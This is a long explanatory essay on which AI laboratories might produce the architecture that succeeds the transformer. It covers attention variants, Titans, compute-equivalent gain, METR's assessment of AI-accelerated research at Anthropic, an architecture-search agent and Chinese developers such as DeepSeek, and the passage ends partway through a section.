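# Which AI laboratories will produce the next fundamental architecture, and how forecasts of laboratory leadership have fared

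## What counts as a fundamental architectural advance, and what it means to lead

A neural network's architecture is the set of computations it performs and how they connect, as distinct from its size, training data and training method. Researchers at Google published the transformer architecture in 2017 as a tool for translation, and it has since spread through most of artificial intelligence. Nine years later, every major large language model on the market uses it, according to MIT Technology Review's *These startups are chasing the next big thing in LLMs*. The candidates to produce the next architectural change of that size include Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, several Chinese developers, and many start-ups and university groups.

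Forecasts of which laboratory will produce the next fundamental architecture are hard to score because, unlike election forecasts, they have no fixed date and no agreed event to resolve them. Language models also change constantly without anyone announcing a successor to the transformer. Barber (2026), in *LLMs are complicated now*, recalls that in 2022 and 2023 Meta's Llama models were a clean stack of identical transformer modules; models of 2026 mix half a dozen kinds of attention and route data selectively through many of their parts. Two observers could see these changes and disagree about whether a fundamental advance had happened and who deserved the credit. Scoring is harder still because the companies with the strongest models mostly keep their parameters closed, so outsiders can't inspect the architecture as they can with an open-weight model.

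### Tokens, attention and the transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The model picks one, adds it to the text and starts again.

Before 2017 the leading design for this job was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network. An LSTM processes a text one token at a time and carries forward a state of fixed size, with gates that control how much old information stays and how much new information enters. Any earlier information the network uses later has to fit into that state. The network also can't start on token 500 until it has finished token 499, which leaves much of the capacity unused on chips that can do thousands of calculations at once.

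Attention deals with the problem of the fixed state. Sebastian Raschka, who maintains a public gallery of model designs, traces its origin to translation systems: Raschka, in *A Visual Guide to Attention Variants in Modern LLMs*, describes how engineers gave recurrent networks a way to reach back to individual words of the source sentence. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, then threw out the recurrence and kept the attention. In their transformer every token yields three vectors, a query, a key and a value. Multiplying one token's query with another token's key gives a relevance score. The network scales the scores down and converts them into positive weights that add up to one (the function that does this is the softmax), and the token's new vector is the average of the value vectors under those weights:

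Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V stack the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and d is the length of a key. In "Ana poured the coffee and drank it", the weight from "it" to "coffee" might be 0.7, with the other 0.3 spread over the rest of the sentence, so the new vector for "it" would consist mostly of information about coffee. Each layer of the original transformer ran eight such calculations, or heads, in parallel, followed by a small feed-forward network that processed every token separately. The model stacked six of these layers. Training processes all the tokens in a sequence at once, which keeps the chips busy.

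The drawback of attention is the number of token pairs it has to compare. In a model that writes text, each token attends to itself and to everything before it, which makes n(n + 1)/2 pairs for a text of n tokens. A text of 10,000 tokens gives about 50 million pairs and one of 20,000 gives about 200 million, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the work. MIT Technology Review gives 50 million as the number of multiplications, which is too low. With the dimensions of the 2017 model (keys of 64 numbers, eight heads, six layers), each pair takes 64 × 8 × 6 = 3,072 multiplications for the scores alone.

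This hardly mattered at first. Vaswani and colleagues give the arithmetic in an attention layer as growing with n²d and that in a recurrent layer with nd², where n is the number of tokens and d now stands for the length of a token's whole vector, 512 numbers in their base model. Attention therefore needs less arithmetic below 512 tokens, and sentences for translation were much shorter than that. At 10,000 tokens, it needs about twenty times as much as the recurrent layer. Developers now offer models that accept a million tokens, which form 500 billion pairs.

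### The main alternatives and additions

Most proposals for changing the transformer try to reduce this computation. Sparse attention computes scores for only some pairs of tokens. In the simplest version, a sliding window, each token attends only to the tokens shortly before it, an idea already present in the 2017 paper. With a window of 1,024 tokens, as in Google's open-weight model Gemma 3, a 10,000-token text needs scores for fewer than 10 million pairs instead of 50 million. The Chinese company DeepSeek trains a small module to score the earlier tokens, and the model attends only to those with the highest scores, wherever they are in the text.

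Linear attention does not compare pairs of tokens. It keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it at each token, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. State-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, also update a fixed-size state at each token, using a somewhat different mathematical rule. The two families overlap enough that *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) lists Mamba under linear attention. Like the LSTM, both lose detail because their summary has a fixed size.

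Hybrid models mix ordinary attention layers with layers of another kind. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) describes the design problem as choosing which K of a network's L layers should keep full attention. Qwen3-Next, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2025, keeps it in one layer in four. Doubling the length of the text still quadruples the attention work in those layers, so the design cuts the quadratic work to a quarter but doesn't eliminate it.

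Mixture of experts addresses a different source of computation, the feed-forward networks. The developer replaces each network with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token through only a few of them. The model can then have far more parameters than it uses on any one token.

### A test for "fundamental"

Compute-equivalent gain, the usual measure of such improvements, is how many times as much computing the old method needs to match the new one, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). An innovation that halves the computing needed to reach a given accuracy has a gain of 2, as defined in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, let the gain vary with the size of the training run. They write it as a function f(C), where the new method needs C/f(C) computing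 to match what the old method achieves with C.

Some invented numbers show why that matters. Take a refinement that always saves half the computing, and an advance whose saving grows:

| Old method uses (FLOP) | Refinement needs | Refinement's gain | Advance needs | Advance's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁹ | 2 | 10¹⁹ | 10 |
| 10²² | 5 × 10²¹ | 2 | 3.2 × 10²⁰ | 32 |
| 10²⁴ | 5 × 10²³ | 2 | 10²² | 100 |

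The gain grows because the two methods have different scaling exponents. A language model's error tends to fall as a power of the computing used, down to a floor that no amount of training removes. If the error above that floor falls as C^(−α) under the old method and as C^(−β) under the new one, with β larger than α, then f(C) grows as C^(1 − α/β). The table assumes that α/β is three quarters, so every ten-thousandfold increase in computing multiplies the gain by ten.

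By the same formula, the gain is exactly 1 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, and in smaller experiments the new architecture does worse than the old. A laboratory that tested it only in those smaller experiments would reject it. The transformer partly fits this pattern. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites evidence that LSTMs are more efficient at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues found different exponents for the two architectures, with the transformer's gain in the tens at 2017 training scales and, by extrapolation, in the hundreds at 2023 scales.

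Refinements with a gain of about two are fairly common. One is the hyper-connection, which widens the path that carries information between layers and which DeepSeek adapted for its V4 model. In *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures*, Raschka reports a test on a 7-billion-parameter model in which hyper-connections matched the ordinary design after roughly half the training tokens, with almost the same arithmetic per token. That is a gain of about two, but a test at one model size can't show whether the gain grows with scale.

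One reasonable test would call a change of architecture fundamental if its compute-equivalent gain over the best existing design grows with the training run and reaches at least tens of times at the largest scales in use. Both conditions matter, because a gain can grow with scale and still be small. Around 2022 developers changed how they divide a computing budget between a bigger model and more data. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the benefit of this change, which isn't architectural, also grows with scale but stays below tenfold over much of the range they consider. Comparing against the best existing design matters as much, because a weaker baseline can make a constant gain look like a growing one. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models appears to become about 63% more efficient each year when measured against an LSTM, but its gain over an ordinary transformer of the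 same size is a constant factor of 2.

By those figures, mixture of experts is a refinement, although nearly every large open-weight model uses it. That classification is provisional because Gundlach and colleagues took the factor of 2 from other work instead of measuring it. They also allow that gains may grow with scale in newer recipes, which increase the number of experts along with the size of the model.

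Hybrids of linear and full attention are harder to classify. Alibaba moved the design from the experimental Qwen3-Next into its main series with Qwen3.5, which Raschka reads as a sign of success. Yet developers keep some full-attention layers because the linear ones retrieve exact details less well. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* gives a theoretical reason to expect this to last, since even an exponential increase in the number of linear layers, relative to full ones, adds only marginally to performance. A model that needs its full-attention layers looks like a modified transformer. The case for calling the design a fundamental advance would be much stronger if a developer removed all of those layers and still matched the best models. Sparse attention is also hard to classify. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* classes it as an advance that depends on large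 amounts of computing, but the reasoning rests on its usefulness for very long texts, and a saving in computation that grows with the length of the text need not grow with the size of the training run.

A text diffusion model starts from a random string of tokens and revises the whole block over several passes, whereas an ordinary model writes one token after another. Inception, a Californian start-up, sells the best-known examples. Its chief executive, Stefano Ermon, told MIT Technology Review that "you're still using a big transformer model" inside, so by the definition of architecture given above, the novelty lies mainly in how the model learns and writes. The benefit is speed. Hiner (2026), in *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics*, reports that Ermon puts Mercury 3 at 1,000 tokens per second and compares its ability with that of the small models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Compute-equivalent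 gain counts only training arithmetic and would miss this saving, so people interested in the price of running models have reason to prefer another test.

The test is also hard to apply properly, because someone has to train the old and new designs at several sizes, some of them very expensive, and publish the results. Forecasters will mostly have to rely on a cruder sign, which is whether the leading developers abandon the old architecture, as they abandoned the LSTM.

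### Three meanings of leading

"Leading" can mean publishing an architecture first, training it first at full scale, or having the model with the best scores. The transformer shows how widely these can differ. Google's researchers published it after training their largest version for three and a half days on one machine with eight chips. Google also used it fairly early, in its search engine in 2019. But OpenAI made the architecture famous with its series of GPT models (the T stands for "transformer") and above all with ChatGPT at the end of 2022. By September 2023 all eight inventors had left Google, and between them they had founded half a dozen start-ups (Toews, 2023, *Transformers Revolutionized AI. What Will Replace Them?*). A forecaster who in 2016 had named Google as the source of the next architecture would have been right about who published it, but during ChatGPT's first months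 would have seemed wrong about who led in the other two senses.

Small refinements spread in the same way. In 2024, academic researchers described how a transformer's layers could share some of their stored keys and values to save memory. Raschka first saw the technique in popular models two years later, in the small versions of Google's Gemma 4. A question about who "produces" the next architecture therefore has to specify whether publishing the paper or building the full-scale model counts, and neither determines who will have the best model.

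Which laboratory leads depends on who does the ranking. In the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first on Arena, a site where users vote on anonymous answers, with Meta fourth and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 seventh, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). In *AI*, a newsletter scoreboard from the same month, Parekh (2026) put OpenAI and Anthropic level and described the frontier as a race between those two. On most accounts, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are the frontier laboratories at the end of 2026, with Meta close behind, at least in users' votes. Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models but trail the frontier by months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, 93 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind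 on cyber*, found a longer lag for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on computer-security tasks.

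## The case for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

The usual argument for the frontier laboratories is that they can run the most experiments and test ideas at full scale, that they hire the strongest researchers, and that their in-house models now do part of the research. These claims are all at least partly true, but some of them bear on who will first train a new architecture at full scale rather than on who will invent it.

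Researchers can rarely predict from theory which design will work, so they have to train models and compare them, which takes computing power. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and computing for experiments matter about equally, so that the rate of discovery grows with the square root of each. On that model, a university group with as many people as a laboratory's team and a hundredth of the computing would find improvements at a tenth of the team's rate. But the model describes a steady flow of similar improvements. A fundamental advance is a single unusual one, and Google's researchers needed only one machine and a few days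 to show what the transformer could do.

The premise about full-scale testing looks stronger, since an architecture whose gain grows with the training run can seem useless in small experiments. Still, a small team can see the growth if it trains at several sizes. The hypothetical advance from the previous section, whose gain rises tenfold with every ten-thousandfold increase in computing, would have a gain of about 3 at 10¹⁸ FLOP and 10 at 10²⁰, and a team that could afford both runs would notice the difference. The team couldn't prove that the trend continues for another five orders of magnitude, and no company will base its next flagship model on that extrapolation without checking it. Full-scale computing therefore helps more with confirming and adopting an architecture than with thinking of it.

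DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis told an audience in London that the company has "thousands of researchers" there (Ahmed, 2026, *Silicon Valley has no monopoly on AI brainpower*). He said that when DeepMind started in 2010, Britain had excellent people whom American companies overlooked, and DeepMind had the field to itself for four or five years. His account supports the case for start-ups about as much as the case for Google, because DeepMind was then a start-up. Large laboratories also lose researchers, including all eight inventors of the transformer.

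The premise about in-house models is the newest and least certain. The three companies differ a good deal on it and in how much they publish.

### Google: a memory that learns while it reads

Google has the best record of invention. Hassabis has claimed that its laboratories made most of the breakthroughs behind today's AI industry. His claim covers game-playing systems and much else besides language models, so it doesn't measure Google's share of architectural inventions, but the transformer alone would make Google a natural favourite.

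Google also continues to publish proposals for what might come next. The best known is Titans, which Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2024) described in *Titans*. It adds to a transformer a memory that goes on learning after training has finished, while the model reads a text. The memory, M, is itself a small neural network. For each token the model computes a key k and a value v, as ordinary attention does, and then updates the memory:

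1. It feeds the key into the memory and measures how far the output is from the value. The error is ‖M(k) − v‖².
2. It computes the gradient of that error, which gives the change in the memory's weights that would reduce the error fastest. A large gradient means that the memory did not predict this token well. The inventors call this surprise.
3. It adds a fraction of the surprise left over from earlier tokens, so the memory keeps recording for a while after something unexpected.
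4. It shrinks the old weights slightly, which is a form of forgetting, and applies the change.

In symbols, with t counting the tokens:

S_t = η S_{t−1} − θ ∇‖M_{t−1}(k_t) − v_t‖²

M_t = (1 − α) M_{t−1} + S_t

Here θ sets the step size, η sets how long past surprise affects updates, and α sets how quickly stored information decays. The model learns to set all three for each token. To retrieve something, it passes a query through the memory without changing the weights.

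A memory consisting of a single number m, which multiplies the key, illustrates the idea. If m is 0.2 and the model processes a token with key 1 and value 0.8, the squared error is 0.36 and its gradient is −1.2. With a step size θ of 0.25, and no leftover surprise or forgetting, m rises to 0.5. If the same token comes again, the gradient is only −0.6 and m rises to 0.65, so each repetition changes the memory less.

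Like the state of an LSTM, this memory has a fixed size, so computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. Simple linear attention keeps its summary in a table of numbers, but this memory is a neural network, which can store more complicated associations when it has several layers. The main versions of Titans also use ordinary attention for recent text, so they are hybrids and hard to call a replacement for the transformer.

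Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) went further in *Nested Learning*. In an ordinary transformer, the information held in attention changes with every token, while the weights of the feed-forward networks stay fixed after training. Their model, Hope, has a series of feed-forward networks that keep updating, some after a short stretch of text and others after a long one. It did better than a transformer of the same size on standard tests of language modelling and common-sense reasoning.

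The largest Hope model in that paper had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens. Its training took about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, around a hundred-thousandth of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. The results are promising, as many small-scale results are, but they don't show a gain that grows with scale. Google is one of the few organisations that could test whether it does.

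Google DeepMind also showed an experimental text diffusion model, Gemini Diffusion, in May 2025. As with Inception's models, its main attraction is speed.

Titans and Nested Learning came from Google Research, which is separate from Google DeepMind, so a forecasting question that names "Google DeepMind" might resolve against it even if Hope became the next fundamental architecture. Google also publishes selectively. It releases the weights of its Gemma models, which lets anyone inspect their design, but it disclosed little about the design of its flagship Gemini 2.5 beyond saying that it was a mixture-of-experts transformer. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding back strategic papers on generative AI for six months. Under that policy, it might not publish a paper as important as *Attention Is All You Need* until its own products were using the result.

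### OpenAI: Altman's bet

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has made the most explicit prediction that a fundamental advance remains to be found. In a talk in March 2026, quoted in Marcus's *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, he bet that there is another architecture to discover that will be "as big of a gain as transformers [were] to LSTMs". He added that he would go and look for a "mega breakthrough". Marcus inserts "with AI's help" in square brackets after this phrase. That insertion fits the goals Altman set OpenAI in October 2025, which were an AI research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

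This is a large claim, since Gundlach and colleagues put the transformer's gain over LSTMs in the tens or hundreds. Altman is betting that a similar gain is still possible over the designs of 2026, which already contain nine years of refinements. In the quoted remark he gives no date and doesn't say that OpenAI will find it, so nobody can score the bet as a forecast about laboratories. It is better evidence of what OpenAI's chief executive thinks is worth searching for.

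Marcus, a cognitive scientist, takes the remark as a concession. He has long argued that bigger language models won't lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work). Altman ridiculed that argument in 2022, and fourteen months before the talk he claimed that OpenAI knew how to build AGI as people usually understand the term. Marcus reasons that Altman must have lost confidence in the old architecture if he now wants a new one. Marcus sees the same change in Hassabis, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other technology executives.

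Marcus's inference is weaker than he suggests. In the quoted words, Altman describes the size of a gain. He doesn't mention AGI or say that progress will stop without a new architecture. Someone can believe that the existing method will reach a goal and also that a much more efficient one exists. Altman concedes only that he doesn't think the transformer is close to the best possible design, which is still notable from the head of a company that made its name with transformers.

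OpenAI has published little about the design of its best models. It withheld GPT-4's architecture from its 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety. The two open-weight gpt-oss models it released in 2025 are refined transformers that use a mixture of experts and alternate full attention with sliding-window attention. OpenAI has since become more open about results. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any further training. He acknowledged that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Kaplan replied the following month with Anthropic's loss curve.

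These curves could help outsiders a little in spotting a much better architecture. It ought to appear as an unusually steep fall in pretraining loss, which doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. But more computing or better data would produce the same fall, so outsiders couldn't identify the cause from the curve alone.

### Anthropic: research it does not publish

Anthropic has not published an architecture comparable to Titans, and it keeps the weights and detailed design of its Claude models private. Much of its best-known technical research is about how transformers work internally, not how to replace them. The case for Anthropic is that it may be improving its models faster than anyone else, using methods that outsiders can't see.

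Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. But "algorithmic progress" includes better data and training methods as well as better architectures, so a company could make a lot of progress without changing the transformer much.

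Staff from the evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, saw internal data on released and unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of what they found persuasive because Anthropic redacted it. The company's stated aim was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

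If Anthropic found a new architecture, outsiders would probably learn of it late, from a leak or from a rival's paper on the same idea. Anthropic therefore seems unlikely to publish the next architecture first. It could more plausibly be the first to train one at full scale, but forecasters might have no way of knowing that it had.

### How much AI speeds up the research

METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from METR of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable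 analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The result also depends on models that the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the estimate was about 1.7 before the latest internal models were added, and that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the underlying rate hadn't changed.

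METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and thought that factors other than AI had probably mattered more in late 2025. The reasons for the 80% estimate are redacted.

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speedup in the research itself. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reasons that a model's capability depends on the amount of computing used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 10ᵃ each year and training compute by 10ᶜ, total progress is a + c. To double that total while compute grows at the old rate, algorithmic progress has to rise from a to 2a + c, which is 2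 + c/a times as fast. That is three times as fast if compute and algorithms contributed equally before, and two and a half times as fast if compute contributed half as much as algorithms.

In Cotra's model, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour when computing for experiments stays the same, so increasing the rate two- to threefold takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra then allows for easy ideas running out sooner and estimates that it takes about ten times the labour, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold, although people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

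In the search for the next architecture, the diminishing returns to research labour may matter more than a tenfold increase in it. If every serious group can rent ten times the labour from a good public AI model, labour no longer separates them and computing for experiments becomes scarcer. That favours rich laboratories, even more so if their internal models are much better than the ones they sell. But if the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, a tenfold advantage in labour would raise it only about threefold, which limits how far other laboratories would fall behind.

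As of October, Google's evidence pointed the other way. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on the model of that name, found that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI is automating some components of the work while humans remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reported that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The laboratory's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing and organisational investment.

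Less than two months later, by contrast, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over as head of Google DeepMind in August 2026, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良* (羅, 2026), an account of the interview, describes this self-improvement as AI help with writing code, designing experiments and analysing results, and reports that he insists human supervision will not disappear.

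The two statements may be compatible. AI can speed up many steps of a project without shortening the whole if the project still has to wait for a training run or a human decision. Google's position could also have changed between October and late November, when it was releasing several new Gemini models. Incentives may also play a part, since a company has reasons to be cautious about acceleration in a safety report and enthusiastic in a newspaper interview. The October statement deserves more weight because it is based on measurements that address a defined question, although Google made them itself.

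Anthropic's position is also more guarded than the headline figure. In an amended stock-market filing of 10 November, it said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. METR and Cotra lean towards an earlier date. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed an early warning threshold.

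Google was close behind Anthropic in October, whereas one might expect Anthropic to be pulling away if AI assistance were already decisive. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Google's Argon at 166 on the public Epoch Capabilities Index, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which shared first place. It was the closest Google had been to the frontier since February. This suggests that a laboratory can keep up without a large speed-up from AI, but the evidence is weak, because extra computing can hide a difference in research speed for a while and Anthropic's best models may be internal.

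These figures measure how fast models get better at tasks with clear answers. A research team can achieve those gains through hundreds of small improvements to data and training, without a new architecture. There is much less evidence on whether AI helps to find one.

### An AI agent that searched for architectures

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) addressed that question directly in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, although on a small scale and with images instead of text. In their case study, which appeared in August, a language model worked for about ten weeks as the only researcher on a design problem. It proposed a change, wrote the code, ran the experiment and recorded the result, keeping the change only if accuracy improved. It tried roughly a hundred ideas and used about 2,400 hours of GPU time.

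The problem was deliberately unfamiliar. An ordinary vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and uses attention to compare them. The agent had to work with a network that instead compares channels, each of which records where one learned feature appears across the picture. Most published recipes are for the ordinary kind, so the agent could not simply copy one.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, accuracy rose from 69.67% to 96.59%. The first change the agent tried, adding a feed-forward network after each attention step, accounted for 79.5% of that gain. The starting design lacked this standard part, which every layer of the 2017 transformer had. The network also grew from 1.7 million to 5.8 million parameters, so some of the gain may come from size alone.

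After about forty ideas, progress had nearly stopped. The researchers then gave the agent access to published papers and let it change the code as well as the settings. The share of its ideas that altered the code rose from 5% to 76%, and it began to succeed again, though the gains were small. Safdar and Saadeldin conclude that the agent "selected" these ideas from the literature and adapted them rather than inventing them. They compare it to a well-read research assistant.

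The agent did worse on ImageNet, a much harder image dataset. Only two of its eighteen ideas helped, together raising accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91%. Most of that gain came from adapting Linformer, a 2020 method that reduces the computation attention requires. The agent repeatedly wrote in its notes that it should move to a "fundamentally different operator family", but its next proposal was usually another small variation on Linformer. Earlier, it had ignored state-space and linear-attention designs, which were in its instructions, until the researchers pressed it to be bolder.

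Much of this caution came from the procedure. An agent that must keep or discard each change after one experiment will settle on a design that no single change improves, even if a much better one exists. This is a very poor rule for finding a fundamental advance, because an architecture whose gains depend on scale may at first perform worse than the design it will eventually beat. The agent had a mild version of this problem when it moved to a harder image dataset and a larger network. Removing a common safeguard against overfitting had raised accuracy by 0.46 points at the small scale but lowered it by 0.60 points at the larger one.

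The study covers one run of one agent on one problem, with networks of at most 27 million parameters. A frontier laboratory could use a better model, run thousands of experiments in parallel and keep working on unpromising ideas for longer. The study is therefore good evidence of what a simple research loop does, but a weak basis for judging the limit of what AI can do.

OpenAI's mathematical results of autumn 2026 show that the limit is much higher in at least one neighbouring field. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models found a way to multiply two very large n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 operations, then proved that no method can use a smaller exponent. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. With the new method, doubling the size of the matrices multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared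 with 8 for the method taught in school. The models also improved on the long-standing n log n method for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The first improvement was very slight, but by late November they had reduced the number of operations to about n times the square root of log n in the standard circuit model and proved that this was optimal, according to Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (2026).

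Those results clearly go beyond selecting from the literature, but they are algorithms rather than neural architectures. A faster way to multiply matrices gives the same product, so a transformer that used it would still be the same transformer. A new algorithm is also easier to check than a new architecture. A proof assistant can confirm an algorithm's operation count without running it, so an AI can make thousands of attempts and check each one. Researchers have to train an architecture to learn whether it is better, and train it at several sizes to learn whether its advantage grows. AI may soon produce more good architectural ideas than anyone can test, and the laboratories with the most computing power would then have the biggest advantage.

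### Product pressure and sunk investment

The most serious objection to the case for the large laboratories is that they have little reason to replace the transformer, even though they have the means. They sell products built on it and compete to release a better model every few months. A researcher can help the next release by making the current design 5% cheaper, but two years spent on a new design will probably produce nothing useful. Llion Jones, who helped to invent the transformer at Google and later co-founded Sakana AI in Tokyo, said at a TED conference in October 2025 that the influx of money and talent into AI had narrowed the research. He blamed investors' demand for returns and researchers' fear that a rival would publish first.

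Past investment has a similar effect, because engineers have spent years fitting chips, software and data centres to the transformer, and a new design has to compete with that. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argued that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software rather than because they are better than the alternatives. The transformer benefited in this way, since it suited chips that do many calculations at once. A successor may fit those chips less well. In the plain form of Titans, for example, the memory updates after every token, which is slow on such chips, so its designers had to rework the calculation to handle blocks of tokens together.

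The laboratories reply that they do both kinds of research. Hassabis said on Google DeepMind's podcast in December 2025 that about half of its effort went into scaling and half into innovation. Altman's bet makes sense only if he thinks the search is worthwhile. Commercial pressure should also favour a very large advance, because a company that ignored one would risk losing its market to a competitor that adopted it. If a training run costs $1 billion, an architecture 30 times as efficient would produce the same model for about $33 million, or a far better one for the original price.

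That reply is convincing about adoption. Once someone has shown a gain of that size at a reasonable scale, all three companies would have strong reasons to switch and the money to do it. It is less convincing about the early years of an idea, when nobody can tell whether it will produce a gain that large or none at all. "Innovation" can also mean better training methods or better memory for existing models, so Hassabis's figure of half doesn't measure how many people are trying to replace the transformer. Product pressure probably does steer the laboratories towards changes they can introduce a few layers at a time, such as hybrids and the main versions of Titans. A design that requires a company to start from scratch is more likely to come from people with no transformer business to protect.

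## The case for Chinese developers

Chinese companies sell transformers too, so they have some of the same reasons to be cautious. They also have far fewer advanced chips than their American rivals, partly because of American export controls. Supporters of the case for Chinese developers believe this scarcity forces engineers to find more efficient designs. They add that Chinese laboratories publish their designs and release the weights, so each can build on the others' work, and that some of the largest downloadable models already use new kinds of attention.

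Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, made the scarcity argument at AGI-Next, a conference in Beijing on 10 January 2026. In the translated transcript, ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), he asks whether innovation comes from the rich or the poor. He said rich laboratories sometimes waste chips on models that turn out to be useless, while poor ones have to design their algorithms and computing systems together. He wondered whether Chinese engineers might also design the next model and its chip together. Alibaba had already missed one such chance. In 2021 its chip team asked him whether models would still be transformers in three years, the time it takes to produce a chip, and he answered that he didn't even know whether he would still be at Alibaba. Three years later, he was still there and models were still transformers.

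DeepSeek is the usual example of a developer working with limited computing resources. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* how the company trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 whose slower connections complied with the export rules of the time. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters to process each token. Training it took about 250 billion operations per token, a tenth of what Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed.

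Chinese laboratories also build on each other's work. Moonshot AI uses DeepSeek's attention design in its models. DeepSeek trained V4 with Muon, a training algorithm that Moonshot had helped to adapt for large models, and took hyper-connections from researchers at ByteDance. But American laboratories can read the same papers while keeping their own work secret, so openness speeds up the whole field without giving Chinese developers much of an advantage. This openness may not last, either, because in October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed that developers get approval before sharing frontier models abroad, although Brand and Lambert (2026) note in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that approval would be automatic for open-source technology.

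### DeepSeek: a smaller memory for attention

When a transformer writes text, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory, because computing them again for every new token would be wasteful. Engineers call this store the KV cache. It grows with the text, and in a long conversation the chip can spend more time fetching the cache than calculating. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with V2 in 2024, stores a compressed version. In V3 it works like this:

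1. The model multiplies a token's vector h, which has about 7,000 numbers, by a learned matrix. The result is a summary c of 512 numbers.
2. It computes a separate key of 64 numbers that carries the token's position. All the attention heads share this key.
3. It stores these 576 numbers and nothing else for that token in that layer.
4. When a later token attends to this one, each head uses its own matrices to recover a key and a value from c, and adds the position key.

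Leaving out the position key, and with i numbering the heads:

c = W_down h,  kᵢ = Wᵢᴷ c,  vᵢ = Wᵢⱽ c

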